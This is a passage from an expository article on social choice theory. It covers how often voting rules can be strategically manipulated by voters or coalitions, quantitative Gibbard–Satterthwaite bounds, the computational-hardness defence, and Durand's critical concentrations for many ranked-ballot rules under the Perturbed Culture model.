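An example from Reyhani and colleagues has eight voters, six with the ranking CAB and two with BAC. Under veto, A wins, and any two CAB voters can make C tie with A by ranking A last. Under the rule with points 3–2–0, C wins, and the two BAC voters can make A tie with C by ranking A first. Ties count as successes because Reyhani and colleagues break them at random, which gives the manipulators' candidate a chance. The smallest successful coalition has two members under both rules, but the organiser needs an average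 of 2.6 interviews to find them under veto, where six voters are suitable, and 6 under the other rule, where only two are.

Reyhani and colleagues calculated exact values for three candidates and 32 voters. Both averages below leave out profiles that no coalition can manipulate.

| Model and rule | Share of elections manipulable | Average smallest coalition | Average interviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
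| Impartial Culture: plurality | 77% | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Impartial Culture: Borda | 87% | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| Impartial Culture: veto | 45% | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Impartial Culture: Copeland | 25% | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Impartial Anonymous Culture: plurality | 29% | 3.1 | 14.8 |
| Impartial Anonymous Culture: Borda | 47% | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| Impartial Anonymous Culture: veto | 50% | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| Impartial Anonymous Culture: Copeland | 9% | 3.9 | 15.2 |

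A Borda coalition needs many more members on average than a plurality coalition, but finding them takes no more interviews because more voters can help. Both BAC and CBA voters can help B under Borda, while only CBA voters can under plurality. In a large electorate under Impartial Culture, a third of voters can help under Borda and a sixth under plurality. With a million voters, the organiser would therefore need about 2,500 interviews for Borda and 2,900 for plurality.

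Copeland's low share of manipulable elections results partly from how the study handles ties. Three-way ties are common under this rule, and with random tie-breaking, producing one doesn't count as a successful manipulation. Under these assumptions, no coalition can manipulate Copeland's method when there are three candidates and an odd number of voters. When an election with 32 voters is manipulable, Copeland's method offers no special protection.

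The interview measure can also include the elections that no coalition can manipulate. The probability that the organiser succeeds within k interviews equals the probability that a random group of k voters contains a manipulating coalition. With 32 voters under Impartial Culture, the probability for a random group of seven is 34% for Borda, 32% for plurality, 31% for veto and 12% for Copeland. Reyhani and colleagues ranked seven rules by each of the three measures in the table under both models, and all six rankings were different.

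## A minimum manipulation probability for every rule

The rates so far are for particular voting rules. Under Impartial Culture, the probability that a single voter can manipulate is of order 1/√n for the common rules. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees just that at least one profile is manipulable, so an undiscovered rule might be manipulable in only a tiny fraction of elections.

Some rules are manipulable at very few profiles, but the obvious examples barely differ from rules that nobody can manipulate. One is the near-dictatorship described earlier, where a single voter's favourite wins at every profile except one. With 100 voters and three candidates, at most 501 profiles are manipulable, fewer than one in 10⁷⁵. Another rule holds a majority vote between A and B but elects C if every voter ranks C first. A voter can gain by lying only if the other 99 all rank C first. The first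 rule is almost a dictatorship and the second almost never elects C, so a useful theorem about all rules has to account for how close a rule is to an unmanipulable one.

### Distance from the immune rules

The distance between two rules is the share of profiles at which they elect different candidates. A rule is at distance at least ε from a class of rules if its distance from every rule in the class is at least ε. The near-dictatorship above is at distance 1/6¹⁰⁰ from a true dictatorship.

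With three or more candidates, only two kinds of voting rule are immune to manipulation. One kind always elects a particular voter's favourite from a fixed set of candidates. The other has exactly two possible winners, and moving one of them up a ballot never makes that candidate lose.

Plurality is far from any dictatorship and from any rule with only two possible winners. With 100 voters and three candidates, each candidate wins roughly a third of the time, so reducing the possible winners to two means changing the winner in about a third of the profiles. Bednay and colleagues' non-dictatorship index measures the distance from the nearest dictatorship, and they estimated it at 0.583 for plurality. The examples below use ε = 0.1, which is cautious for a rule like plurality.

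### From three candidates to any number

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proved the first general result. It assumed Impartial Culture and defined a voter's *manipulation power* as the probability that a randomly chosen ballot benefits that voter at a random profile. In the earlier plurality example with three voters, 96 combinations of profile, voter and ballot are profitable. There are 216 profiles and six possible ballots, so the three voters' powers add up to 96/1,296, or about 0.074.

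Suppose a rule for three candidates is at distance at least ε from every dictatorship and from every rule with at most two possible winners. Then the voters' powers add up to at least Cε⁶, where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the rule or the number of voters. If the rule is also *neutral*, meaning it treats all candidates alike, the sum is at least C′ε² for another positive constant C′. At most n voters can gain at any one profile, so the share of manipulable profiles is at least of order 1/n.

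Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2018), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, covered four or more candidates, but only for neutral rules. If such a rule is at distance at least ε from every dictatorship, then with n voters and m candidates the share of manipulable profiles is at least

ε² / (10⁴ n³ m³⁰)

They also showed that, in this share of profiles, some voter can gain just by rearranging four neighbouring candidates on their ballot.

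Neutrality can conflict with treating all voters alike. Suppose 100 voters split evenly between the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Renaming A as B, B as C, C as D and D as A leaves the tally unchanged. A neutral rule would have to rename the winner too, but a rule that treats voters alike must pick the same winner whenever the tally is the same. So no rule with a single winner has both properties for 100 voters and four candidates, though such rules exist for 101 voters. Many real rules break ties alphabetically and are therefore not neutral. Some elections even include candidates who cannot win, such as a man who died before the 2010 New York State Senate election and still received 828 votes.

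Mossel and Rácz (2018), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the assumption. For any rule with three or more candidates at distance at least ε from the immune rules, the share of manipulable profiles is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶)

The exponents are so large partly because this theorem uses a stricter definition of distance. The earlier theorems measured distance from a wider class, which includes every rule that depends on a single voter or has at most two possible winners. Some rules in this class are easy to manipulate. For example, if only A and B can win and the one with *less* support wins, voters have a reason to lie, but the earlier theorems guarantee nothing about this rule. Mossel and Rácz handled such rules with an extra step, which accounts for n⁶⁰ of the n⁶⁷.

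### Where three regions meet

Isaksson and colleagues proved their theorem with a geometric argument. They treat each profile as a point and join two points if the profiles differ in one voter's ballot. A voting rule then divides the points into regions, one for each winner. Every manipulation crosses a border between two regions, but not every such change is a manipulation. For example, if changing one voter's ballot from ABC to BAC changes the winner from A to B, a voter with either ranking gets their first choice by reporting it honestly.

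Manipulation becomes unavoidable near places where three regions meet. Take plurality with three voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, and suppose the third voter votes for A. The winner then depends on the other two:

| | Voter 2 votes for A | Voter 2 votes for B | Voter 2 votes for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1 votes for A | A | A | A |
| Voter 1 votes for B | A | B | A |
| Voter 1 votes for C | A | A | C |

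When voter 1 votes for B and voter 2 votes for C, A wins. Voter 1 could elect C instead, and voter 2 could elect B, so all three regions meet here. If both voters rank A second, neither would gain by doing so. But if voter 1's ranking were BCA instead of BAC, voter 1 would gain by voting for C, so changing this one ballot makes the profile manipulable.

The general argument is similar. Near a meeting point, fixing all but two ballots leaves a two-voter rule that has at least three possible winners and isn't a dictatorship. The original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that some way of filling in those two ballots gives a manipulable profile.

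The harder task is to show that meeting points are common. Isaksson and colleagues first proved that a neutral rule far from dictatorship has a large border between the regions of A and B, and another between those of C and D. They then drew a path from every crossing of the A–B border to every crossing of the C–D border, changing one voter's ballot at a time. A path that starts between A and B and ends between C and D must reach a point where a third candidate can win, unless it runs into a manipulable profile first. Each path therefore leads to a manipulable profile, and the paths are arranged so that not too many lead to the same one. Dividing the number of paths by the most that can share a profile gives a lower bound of

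ε² / (2n³ m⁶ (m!)²)

The sizes of the two borders contribute ε² and two of the three factors of n, and the length of the paths contributes the third. The factor (m!)² grows very fast as candidates are added. Isaksson and colleagues replaced it with a power of m by repeating the argument with smaller steps, each swapping two neighbouring candidates on one ballot. This gave the bound with m³⁰, which is weaker than the bound with (m!)² when there are fewer than 20 candidates.

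Without neutrality, the two large borders may share a candidate, so Mossel and Rácz looked for profiles on both an A–B border and an A–C border. They grouped profiles by which voters prefer A to B. In one case, the A–B border contains nearly all the profiles in many groups, so where voters rank C hardly affects whether a profile is on it. If the A–C border behaves the same way, they need to show that a condition on preferences between A and B often holds together with a condition on preferences between A and C. These preferences are only partly correlated, and an inequality called *reverse hypercontractivity* shows that if each condition has probability at least p, both hold with probability at least p³.

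In the other case, the A–B border fills only part of many groups and has a large edge inside them. Near this edge there is either a manipulable profile or what *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) calls a *local dictator*. This is a voter who can reorder a block of neighbouring candidates on their ballot, and whichever candidate they put at the top of the block wins. A rule far from dictatorship can't have local dictators everywhere, and manipulable profiles appear where a local dictator loses this power.

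### An argument through Arrow's theorem

The proof for three candidates by Friedgut and colleagues instead starts with a voter who changes the winner from A to another candidate by moving C down the ballot, without changing the order of A and B. If the voter's original ranking puts the new winner above A, a voter who truly holds that ranking would gain by reporting the new one. If not, the new ranking still puts A above the new winner, so a voter who truly holds the new ranking would gain by reporting the original. One of the two profiles is therefore manipulable, so if manipulation is rare, the voters' opinions of C seldom affect whether A or B wins.

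Friedgut and colleagues then used the rule to build a collective ranking. To compare A and B, they took all the profiles with the same individual preferences between A and B and checked which of the two wins more often. Repeating this for every pair gives a method that compares any two candidates without regard to the third. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, such a method must sometimes produce a cycle unless it is a dictatorship or has a similar defect. By quantitative versions of the theorem, if cycles are rare, the method must be close to one of these defective methods. In that case, the original rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners.

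The exponent 6 comes from combining two of these steps. By the quantitative Arrow theorem, the probability of a cycle is at least proportional to ε³. That probability is also at most proportional to the square root of the total manipulation power, so the total manipulation power is at least proportional to ε⁶. For neutral rules, a stronger version of Arrow's theorem has ε in place of ε³, which gives a bound proportional to ε².

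### How small the bounds are

The constant C in the three-candidate theorem is so small that the bound is useful only in theory. Friedgut and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which the total manipulation power is at least about 10⁻⁸ε⁶/n⁶. Dividing by n gives a bound on the share of manipulable profiles. The table compares this bound with the others for 100 voters and ε = 0.1.

| Theorem | Candidates | Lower bound | Value |
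| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friedgut and colleagues, second version | 3 | 10⁻⁸ε⁶ / n⁷ | 10⁻²⁸ |
| Mossel and Rácz, simpler theorem | 3 | ε⁵ / (4n⁷m¹²(m!)⁴) | 4 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Mossel and Rácz, main theorem | 3 | ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶) | 10⁻²⁶⁷ |
| Isaksson and colleagues, simpler theorem | 4 | ε² / (2n³m⁶(m!)²) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Isaksson and colleagues, main theorem | 4 | ε² / (10⁴n³m³⁰) | 10⁻³⁰ |

Under plurality, the actual share of manipulable profiles is about 14% with three candidates and 19% with four. The bound of 10⁻²⁶⁷ is weaker than the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem at this size, because that theorem guarantees at least one manipulable profile out of about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷, a share of about 10⁻⁷⁸. With three candidates and ε = 0.1, the main theorem of Mossel and Rácz guarantees more than one manipulable profile only when there are at least about 400 voters.

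How the bounds change as the electorate grows matters more. Doubling the number of voters divides the bounds of Isaksson and colleagues by 8. For the near-dictatorship at the start of this section, going from 100 voters to 200 reduces the manipulable share from just under 10⁻⁷⁵ to less than 10⁻¹⁵². The theorems rule out such an exponential decline for any rule that stays a fixed distance from the immune ones, but they allow the share to fall to zero more slowly, as it does for the common rules.

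The true minimum is probably much higher than any of these bounds. Mossel and Rácz did not try to optimise their bound and doubted that their techniques could give the best possible one. Isaksson and colleagues suspected that the minimum for neutral rules might even rise as candidates are added. Mossel and Rácz also left open whether, for every rule that treats voters alike, the expected number of voters who can manipulate is at least of order √n, as it is under plurality. The share of manipulable profiles under plurality is only of order 1/√n, but at such a profile a number of voters proportional to n can each manipulate alone.

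### Random lies and the hardness defence

These theorems are also relevant to the hardness defence of Bartholdi and colleagues. A voter can't try every ballot when there are many candidates (20 candidates allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ballots), so hardness might offer real protection.

By the theorem of Isaksson and colleagues, some manipulations are easy to find even then. A ballot with 20 candidates has 17 blocks of four neighbours, and each block has 23 other orders, so a voter has at most 391 ballots of this kind to test. Anyone who knows the other votes and can compute the winner can test them all. A random attempt also works sometimes. Pick a profile and a voter at random, then shuffle four neighbouring candidates on that voter's ballot. The voter gains with probability at least

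ε² / (10⁹ n⁴ m³⁴)

Computer scientists call a probability *negligible* if it eventually falls below every inverse polynomial, and this one does not. Isaksson and colleagues concluded that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely", and Mossel and Rácz extended the conclusion to rules that aren't neutral. But neither result gives a fast method for the elections that are hard to manipulate, and most manipulable elections could still be hard ones.

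Earlier work had tried to show that manipulation is usually easy, including Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's 2006 paper *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*. Friedgut and colleagues point out that these results cover only particular families of rules and concern coalitions rather than single voters.

### Junta distributions

Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed *junta distributions*, which are meant to concentrate on hard instances of a problem. They reasoned that an algorithm that does well on these should also do well on any reasonable distribution. They found a simple greedy procedure for manipulating rules that award fixed points for each place, when votes carry different weights. Under a junta distribution, its probability of failure is at most an inverse polynomial in the number of voters.

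A junta distribution has to meet three basic conditions, plus two that are specific to voting:

- **Hardness:** the problem is still NP-hard when restricted to the instances that can occur.
- **Balance:** neither "yes" nor "no" is almost always the right answer.
- **Dichotomy:** every instance either has probability zero or is not too improbable.

Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas*, showed that the three basic conditions are too weak. They applied the conditions to SAT, a standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. For formulas of each length, a distribution can put nearly all its weight on one that obviously has a solution and one that obviously doesn't, and spread the rest thinly over all the others. Such a distribution meets all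 three conditions, and an algorithm that recognises just the two obvious formulas is almost always right. The reasoning used for voting would then imply that SAT is easy under any reasonable distribution, which few researchers believe.

Erdélyi and colleagues did not claim to have refuted the voting result, since Procaccia and Rosenschein had used extra conditions to obtain it and had never applied the idea to SAT. But nobody had proved that success on a junta distribution carries over to other distributions, as the definition was meant to ensure.

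An earlier version of the paper, *On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying*, also objected to the term "average-case complexity" for this work. Procaccia and Rosenschein, like Conitzer and Sandholm before them, measured how often an algorithm gives the right answer, whereas average-case complexity concerns running time. A method that solves 99.9% of elections instantly can still have an enormous average running time if the remaining 0.1% take long enough.

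### Looking for hard elections

In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, Walsh experimentally studied veto with three candidates and weighted votes, a case in which manipulation by a coalition is NP-hard. The other voters have already voted, and the coalition wants to elect C. Its members should never veto C, so they only have to decide how to divide their vetoes between A and B. This is a version of *number partitioning*, the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums.

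Walsh generated 10,000 random elections for each setting. When n voters had cast random vetoes, a coalition of k could elect its candidate with probability close to

1 − (2/3)e^(−k/√n)

With no coalition, the candidate wins a third of the time. If 10,000 others have voted, 100 manipulators raise this to about 75% and 200 raise it to about 91%. The curve did not change noticeably with the size of the weights.

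The computer settled all these elections with very little searching, even when the coalition was just large enough to have a chance. Walsh's explanation is that by the time a coalition is large enough to matter, the gaps between the candidates are usually so large that how it splits its vetoes makes no difference. His calculation, which he presents as a heuristic argument and not a proof, suggests that hard cases become exponentially rare as the coalition grows.

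Walsh found hard cases only by constructing them. In his "hung" elections, all the other voters veto C, and the coalition has exactly twice their total weight. To elect C when the others' vetoes weigh 10, the coalition must put exactly 10 on A and 10 on B. A coalition with weights 7, 6, 4 and 3 can do this, but one with weights 9, 5, 4 and 2 can't. With many members and large weights, finding an exact split can take a very long time. The hardest cases appeared when the weights had about as many binary digits as the coalition had members. Adding one voter with a random veto made the problem easy again, as long as that voter's weight was similar to a manipulator's.

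Walsh also studied instant-runoff voting in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) and later work. Instant-runoff voting is a stronger test of the hardness defence because it is NP-hard to manipulate even for one unweighted voter. According to Mossel and colleagues, Walsh again found a smooth rise in the coalition's chance of success. Coleman and Teague found algorithms that manipulate the rule efficiently when the number of candidates or voters is fixed, and their experiments showed that fairly small coalitions can change the order of elimination. But they also found that a simple greedy method fails in most random elections.

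### What defenders of hardness can reply

A guaranteed success rate of 10⁻³⁰ is negligible in practice, so the theorems are poor evidence about real elections. That doesn't show the common rules are safe, because their actual rates are far higher. It would be a reason to favor a new rule with a rate close to the bounds, if anyone found one.

The theorems' guarantees are largest with three or four candidates, where hardness offers no protection anyway. With 20 candidates, 100 voters and ε = 0.1, the main bound of Isaksson and colleagues is only about 10⁻⁵¹. Xia and Conitzer proved in 2008 that a random manipulation succeeds with probability at least of order 1/n under many common rules, including Borda, maximin and instant-runoff voting. But they treated the number of candidates as fixed and did not work out how the probability depends on it, so their result has little bearing on hardness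 either.

Friedgut and colleagues also raise the possibility that only a few voters can find a manipulation efficiently. A random voter would still succeed with non-negligible probability, as the theorems require. This could describe some rules, but not plurality, where a large part of the electorate can usually manipulate a profile if anyone can.

The most serious objection is that all these theorems assume Impartial Culture. Some assumption about the distribution of profiles is necessary, because for any rule, some distribution puts all its weight on profiles where nobody can manipulate. Berker and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the worst profile instead of a typical one. The proof of their limit on manipulation leverage, which Borda attains, also relies on finding points where regions meet, in this case the regions of all m candidates. Neither a worst-case result nor a theorem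 about voters who choose their rankings at random can show how often real voters would face such a profile.

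## What happens when one ranking is more common than the others

Impartial Culture gives no candidate an advantage, but in most real elections some candidate is more popular than the rest. The *Perturbed Culture* models this with one parameter, the concentration θ. Each voter independently holds one shared ranking with probability θ, and otherwise draws a ranking uniformly at random. Suppose the shared ranking is alphabetical, so A is the favourite. With three candidates and θ = 0.1, a voter holds the ranking A B C with probability 0.25 and each of the other five rankings with probability 0.15.

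Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced the model in 1967 to assess how much cycles in majority voting matter in practice. As the electorate grows, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner approaches a positive limit under Impartial Culture but falls to zero under the Perturbed Culture for any positive θ. The voters with the shared ranking all put A first, and the others split about evenly between A and any rival, so A leads each rival by θn votes on average. The standard deviation of this lead is only of order √n. With θ = 0.01 and a million voters, the lead averages 10,000 votes, with a standard deviation of about 1,000.

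In 2025 Durand showed that the coalitional manipulation rates of plurality, plurality with runoff and instant-runoff voting also change abruptly with θ, and a year later extended the result to nearly all the standard rules that use ranked ballots. Each rule has a *critical concentration*. As the electorate grows, the manipulation rate tends to 1 if θ is below this value and to 0 if θ is above it. Physicists call such a sudden change a phase transition. A rule with a low critical concentration resists coalitions even when there is little agreement among voters.

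### The threshold for plurality

With m candidates, A gets first places from everyone who holds the shared ranking and from one in m of the other voters. A's average share of the first places is therefore

θ + (1 − θ)/m

A coalition for B can include anyone who prefers B to A. Nobody with the shared ranking does, but half of the others do, so the coalition's share of the electorate is at most (1 − θ)/2. If all these voters put B first, B wins when

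(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m

This simplifies to θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2). The calculation is the same for every other rival, so this fraction is plurality's critical concentration. For five candidates it is 3/13, or about 0.23. At θ = 0.2, A has 36% of the first places and 40% of voters prefer B to A, which is enough to elect B. At θ = 0.3, A has 44% and only 35% prefer B, which is too few.

These figures are averages. The shares in a random profile will differ from them, but by the law of large numbers the differences shrink as the electorate grows. At θ = 0.3, A's share of first places is on average 9 percentage points larger than the share of voters who prefer B, and in a large electorate random variation almost never closes that gap.

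The manipulation rate approaches its limit exponentially fast. Durand proved this with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its expected value. In the example with five candidates and θ = 0.3, applying the inequality directly shows that the probability of some rival having enough potential supporters is at most about 7% with 1,000 voters and 0.12% with 2,000, and is below one in 100 million with 5,000. Convergence is slower when θ is closer to the threshold. Halving the distance between them roughly quadruples the number of voters needed for the same guarantee.

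Below the threshold, a successful coalition exists but must be very large. With five candidates, a million voters and θ = 0.2, A has about 360,000 first places and B has about 160,000. Another 240,000 voters prefer B to A, and more than 200,000 of them must switch to B. Under Impartial Culture, by contrast, a coalition of order √n is usually enough. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* notes that large-scale coordination may be unrealistic and interprets the manipulation rate mainly as a measure of regret, meaning how often a group of voters learns after a sincere election that it could have had a better result.

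### Plurality with runoff

As in the three-candidate case, a coalition that wants B to win a runoff election has to keep A out of the final. It must therefore lift both B and a third candidate, say C, above A in the first round. The voters who prefer A to B still vote sincerely. They include all of A's first-place supporters and half of C's, so before the coalition votes, A has θ + (1 − θ)/m, C has (1 − θ)/(2m) and B has nothing. To draw level with A, the two candidates need these shares of the electorate from the coalition:

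- B needs θ + (1 − θ)/m
- C needs θ + (1 − θ)/(2m)

The coalition's share is at most (1 − θ)/2. It can supply the votes that B and C both need only if θ is at most (m − 3)/(5m − 3), which is 1/11 for five candidates. At θ = 0.05, B needs 24% of all votes and C needs 14.5%, a total of 38.5%, and the coalition has 47.5%. At θ = 0.1, B needs 28% and C needs 19%, a total of 47%, but the coalition has only 45%.

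Below the threshold, the coalition must also make sure that B beats C in the final. Durand found a way to divide the coalition's votes to achieve this. Since voters can't split their ballots, the proof must also show that B still wins if the proportions are slightly wrong. Plurality doesn't need this step because all the manipulators can cast the same ballot.

With three candidates the threshold is zero, because any positive θ gives A more than a third of the first places on average, which is enough to be safe.

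### Why instant-runoff voting has a threshold of zero

Under instant-runoff voting, A only has to avoid coming last in each round, rather than finish in the top two of a large field. When k candidates remain, A's expected share of the votes is θ + (1 − θ)/k. If θ is positive, this is more than 1/k, the average across the remaining candidates, and a candidate whose actual share is above that average can't be last.

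Durand calls a candidate a *Super Condorcet Winner* if they have more than the average number of first places in every group of two or more candidates that includes them, after the other candidates are struck from the ballots. For groups of two, this is the ordinary definition of a Condorcet winner. In the first eleven-voter profile (5 BAC, 4 ACB, 2 CAB), A meets the condition in all three groups:

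| Group | First places for A | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C | 4 | 3.67 |
| A and B | 6 | 5.5 |
| A and C | 9 | 5.5 |

No coalition can manipulate instant-runoff voting against a Super Condorcet Winner. Suppose A is a Super Condorcet Winner and a coalition wants to elect B instead. For B to win, A must be eliminated while B is still in the count. In any round with both candidates, every voter who ranks A first among the remaining candidates prefers A to B and is therefore not in the coalition, so A keeps all these votes. Because A is a Super Condorcet Winner, they exceed the average per remaining candidate, so some other candidate has fewer votes and A is not eliminated.

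In the Perturbed Culture, the probability that A is a Super Condorcet Winner tends to 1 for any positive θ and any number of candidates. The critical concentration of instant-runoff voting is therefore zero. The same argument applies to several variants, including the *exhaustive ballot*, in which voters vote again after each elimination, and a version that first checks for a Condorcet winner.

Even when the threshold is zero, a slight preference for A may not protect a small electorate from manipulation. With 1,000 voters and θ = 0.01, A leads each rival by an average of only ten votes, with a standard deviation of about 32, so A often isn't a Condorcet winner. With a million voters, the average lead is ten times its standard deviation.

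Instant-runoff voting also has well-known drawbacks. It can eliminate a Condorcet winner, and a candidate can lose because some voters ranked them higher. People who reject it for these reasons need to know which other rule best resists manipulation by coalitions.

### Three kinds of protected Condorcet winner

Many of the alternatives are Condorcet-consistent. Under these rules, a coalition for B cannot stop a Condorcet winner A from beating B, so it has to make A lose to some third candidate C. Coalition members can all rank C above A. The only voters certain to support A against C are those who prefer A to both B and C. In the Perturbed Culture their average share is

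θ + (1 − θ)/3

because A comes first among any three candidates on a third of the random ballots. How large this share has to be depends on the rule.

**Pair-Safe Condorcet Winners.** Under maximin, B's score can be no higher than the number of voters who prefer B to A, which the coalition cannot increase. To elect B, the coalition has to push A's score in some other contest down to that level. Durand calls A a *Pair-Safe Condorcet Winner* if this is impossible, meaning that for all rivals B and C, more voters prefer A to both B and C than prefer B to A. (B and C can be the same candidate, in which case the condition says that A beats B.) On average, the condition holds in the Perturbed Culture if

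θ + (1 − θ)/3 > (1 − θ)/2

or θ > 1/7, regardless of the number of candidates. When θ is below 1/7, the coalition can succeed if all its members rank B first and A last, with the others in alphabetical order.

Ranked pairs and Schulze's method have the same threshold because, under both, B cannot win if A's lowest head-to-head score is higher than B's score against A. *Young's rule* elects the candidate who needs the fewest voters removed to become the Condorcet winner. It sometimes elects B even when A's lowest score is higher than B's score against A, but Durand proved that it too is immune whenever there is a Pair-Safe Condorcet Winner.

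*Viennot's rule* also has a threshold of 1/7, though the derivation is different. In each round, the rule takes the two candidates with the fewest first places and eliminates the loser of their head-to-head contest. A coalition for B has to force A into a contest with C. When three candidates remain, this requires B to have more first places than A, which gives the same inequality as for maximin. But the rule does not always protect a Pair-Safe Condorcet Winner.

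The condition is sufficient for immunity but not necessary. In the first eleven-voter profile, A isn't Pair-Safe, because only 4 voters prefer A to both B and C, while 5 prefer B to A. Yet no coalition can manipulate maximin there. If the B supporters rank A last, C beats both A and B and wins.

**Set-Safe Condorcet Winners.** Baldwin's method repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, and Nanson's method eliminates every candidate whose score is below average. A candidate's Borda score is their total votes across all head-to-head contests, and the average is the score a candidate would get with half the votes in each contest. A can therefore survive some losses if it beats B by enough to make up for them.

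A is a *Set-Safe Condorcet Winner* if this is true for every rival B. Count how far A is above half the votes against B. Then, for each other candidate C, count how far below half the number of voters who prefer A to both B and C is, or zero if it isn't below half. The first number must be greater than the sum of the others. In the Perturbed Culture, A is above half by θ/2 against B, and for θ below 1/4 the shortfall against each of the other m − 2 candidates is (1 − 4θ)/6. The condition becomes

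θ/2 > (m − 2)(1 − 4θ)/6

or θ > (m − 2)/(4m − 5). Every additional candidate gives the coalition another contest in which to reduce A's score, so the threshold rises from 1/7 with three candidates to 1/5 with five.

This threshold also applies to two rules that don't use Borda scores directly. *Kemeny's rule* considers every possible ranking of the candidates and counts how often it disagrees with a voter about a pair of candidates. It then elects the top candidate of the ranking with the fewest disagreements. Suppose a coalition wants a ranking with B at the top and A somewhere below. If A is Set-Safe, moving A to the top always reduces the number of disagreements, so a ranking headed by B can't be the best one. Dodgson's rule, which counts swaps of neighbouring candidates, has the same threshold, but a Set-Safe Condorcet Winner isn't always protected under it. Durand's example has 100 voters:

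| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 40 | A B C D E |
| 36 | B A C D E |
| 12 | C D A B E |
| 12 | C E A B D |

A beats B 64–36 and is Set-Safe. If the 36 voters in the second row move A to last place, A has 40 votes against C and needs 11 more for a majority. Each extra vote takes at least two swaps, because D or E stands between C and A on the ballots where A could gain one. A therefore needs 22 swaps to become the Condorcet winner. B needs 15 more votes against A, which take one swap each on the ballots in the first row, so B wins. A simplified version of the rule counts missing votes instead of swaps, which gives A a total of 11 and B a total of 15, so the manipulation fails. The extra swaps past D or E don't affect the result near the average profile of the Perturbed Culture, so both versions have the same threshold.

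**Resistant Condorcet Winners.** Durand (2015), in *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, had already studied the strictest of these conditions. A is a *Resistant Condorcet Winner* if, for any two rivals B and C, more than half of all voters prefer A to both. A coalition for B then can't make A lose to anyone, so every Condorcet-consistent rule elects A and is immune. In the Perturbed Culture, the condition is

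θ + (1 − θ)/3 > 1/2

or θ > 1/4. No Condorcet-consistent rule can have a critical concentration above 1/4.

Black's rule reaches this maximum, as do Copeland's method with at least five candidates and *Slater's rule* with at least four. Slater's rule elects the top candidate of the ranking that contradicts the fewest majority results. Copeland's and Slater's rules ignore the size of a majority, so a narrow loss to C harms A as much as a heavy one. Under Black's rule, a single narrow loss stops A from being the Condorcet winner. The Borda count then decides the election, and the coalition can arrange its ballots so that B wins.

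Black's rule still does better than Borda alone when there are more than three candidates. Durand found in earlier work that almost all classical voting systems become strictly less manipulable with a preliminary test that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. For five candidates in the Perturbed Culture, adding this test to Borda lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/4.

Every Resistant Condorcet Winner is Set-Safe, and every Set-Safe Condorcet Winner is Pair-Safe. Being a Super Condorcet Winner neither implies nor follows from any of these properties. In the eleven-voter profile, A is a Super Condorcet Winner but not Pair-Safe. For the reverse case, suppose one of nine voters ranks A first, and B, C, D and E each have two supporters, all of whom rank A second. For any two rivals, five voters prefer A to both, so A is a Resistant Condorcet Winner. But A has only one first place, so instant-runoff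 voting eliminates it in the first round, and it is not a Super Condorcet Winner.

### Borda, Bucklin and rules based on last places

For Borda, a coalition's best attempt puts B first and A last. A still beats B by θ of all votes. Against each of the other m − 2 candidates, B gets (1 − θ)/3 more of the votes than A does, and all these advantages count towards B's Borda score. B overtakes A if

(m − 2)(1 − θ)/3 > θ

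which gives a threshold of (m − 2)/(m + 1). (The coalition can divide its lower places so that nobody else overtakes B.) With many candidates the threshold approaches 1, so only near-unanimity protects A.

*Bucklin's rule* starts by counting only first places. If no candidate has more than half the voters, it adds second places, then third places, until someone does, and the candidate with the highest total then wins. If A has a majority of first places, A wins immediately, and no coalition can change that. On average, A has this majority when θ + (1 − θ)/m is above 1/2, or θ > (m − 2)/(2m − 2). Below this threshold, the count goes on to second places, where the shared ranking helps B instead of A.

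Coombs's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places. A coalition that puts A last gives A a share (1 − θ)/2 of the last places. Sincere voters give the last candidate in the shared ranking a share θ + (1 − θ)/(2m). A is eliminated first if A's share is larger, which happens when θ < (m − 1)/(3m − 1). The *Kim–Roush rule* eliminates every candidate who has more than the average number of last places. The coalition then only needs (1 − θ)/2 to exceed 1/m, which is easier and happens when θ < (m − 2)/m.

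Veto has a threshold of 1, so in a large electorate a coalition can almost always manipulate it at any positive θ below 1. Manipulation is less likely under Impartial Culture, where about half of large three-candidate elections are immune because the runner-up has more than a third of the last places. When θ is positive, voters who rank A B C add last places to C, which pushes A's and B's shares of last places below a third. One of them wins, and a coalition can then elect the other.

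### How the order changes with the number of candidates

The table gives the critical concentrations that Durand derived, with values for three numbers of candidates and the limit as more are added.

| Rule | Critical concentration | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality with runoff | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
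| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
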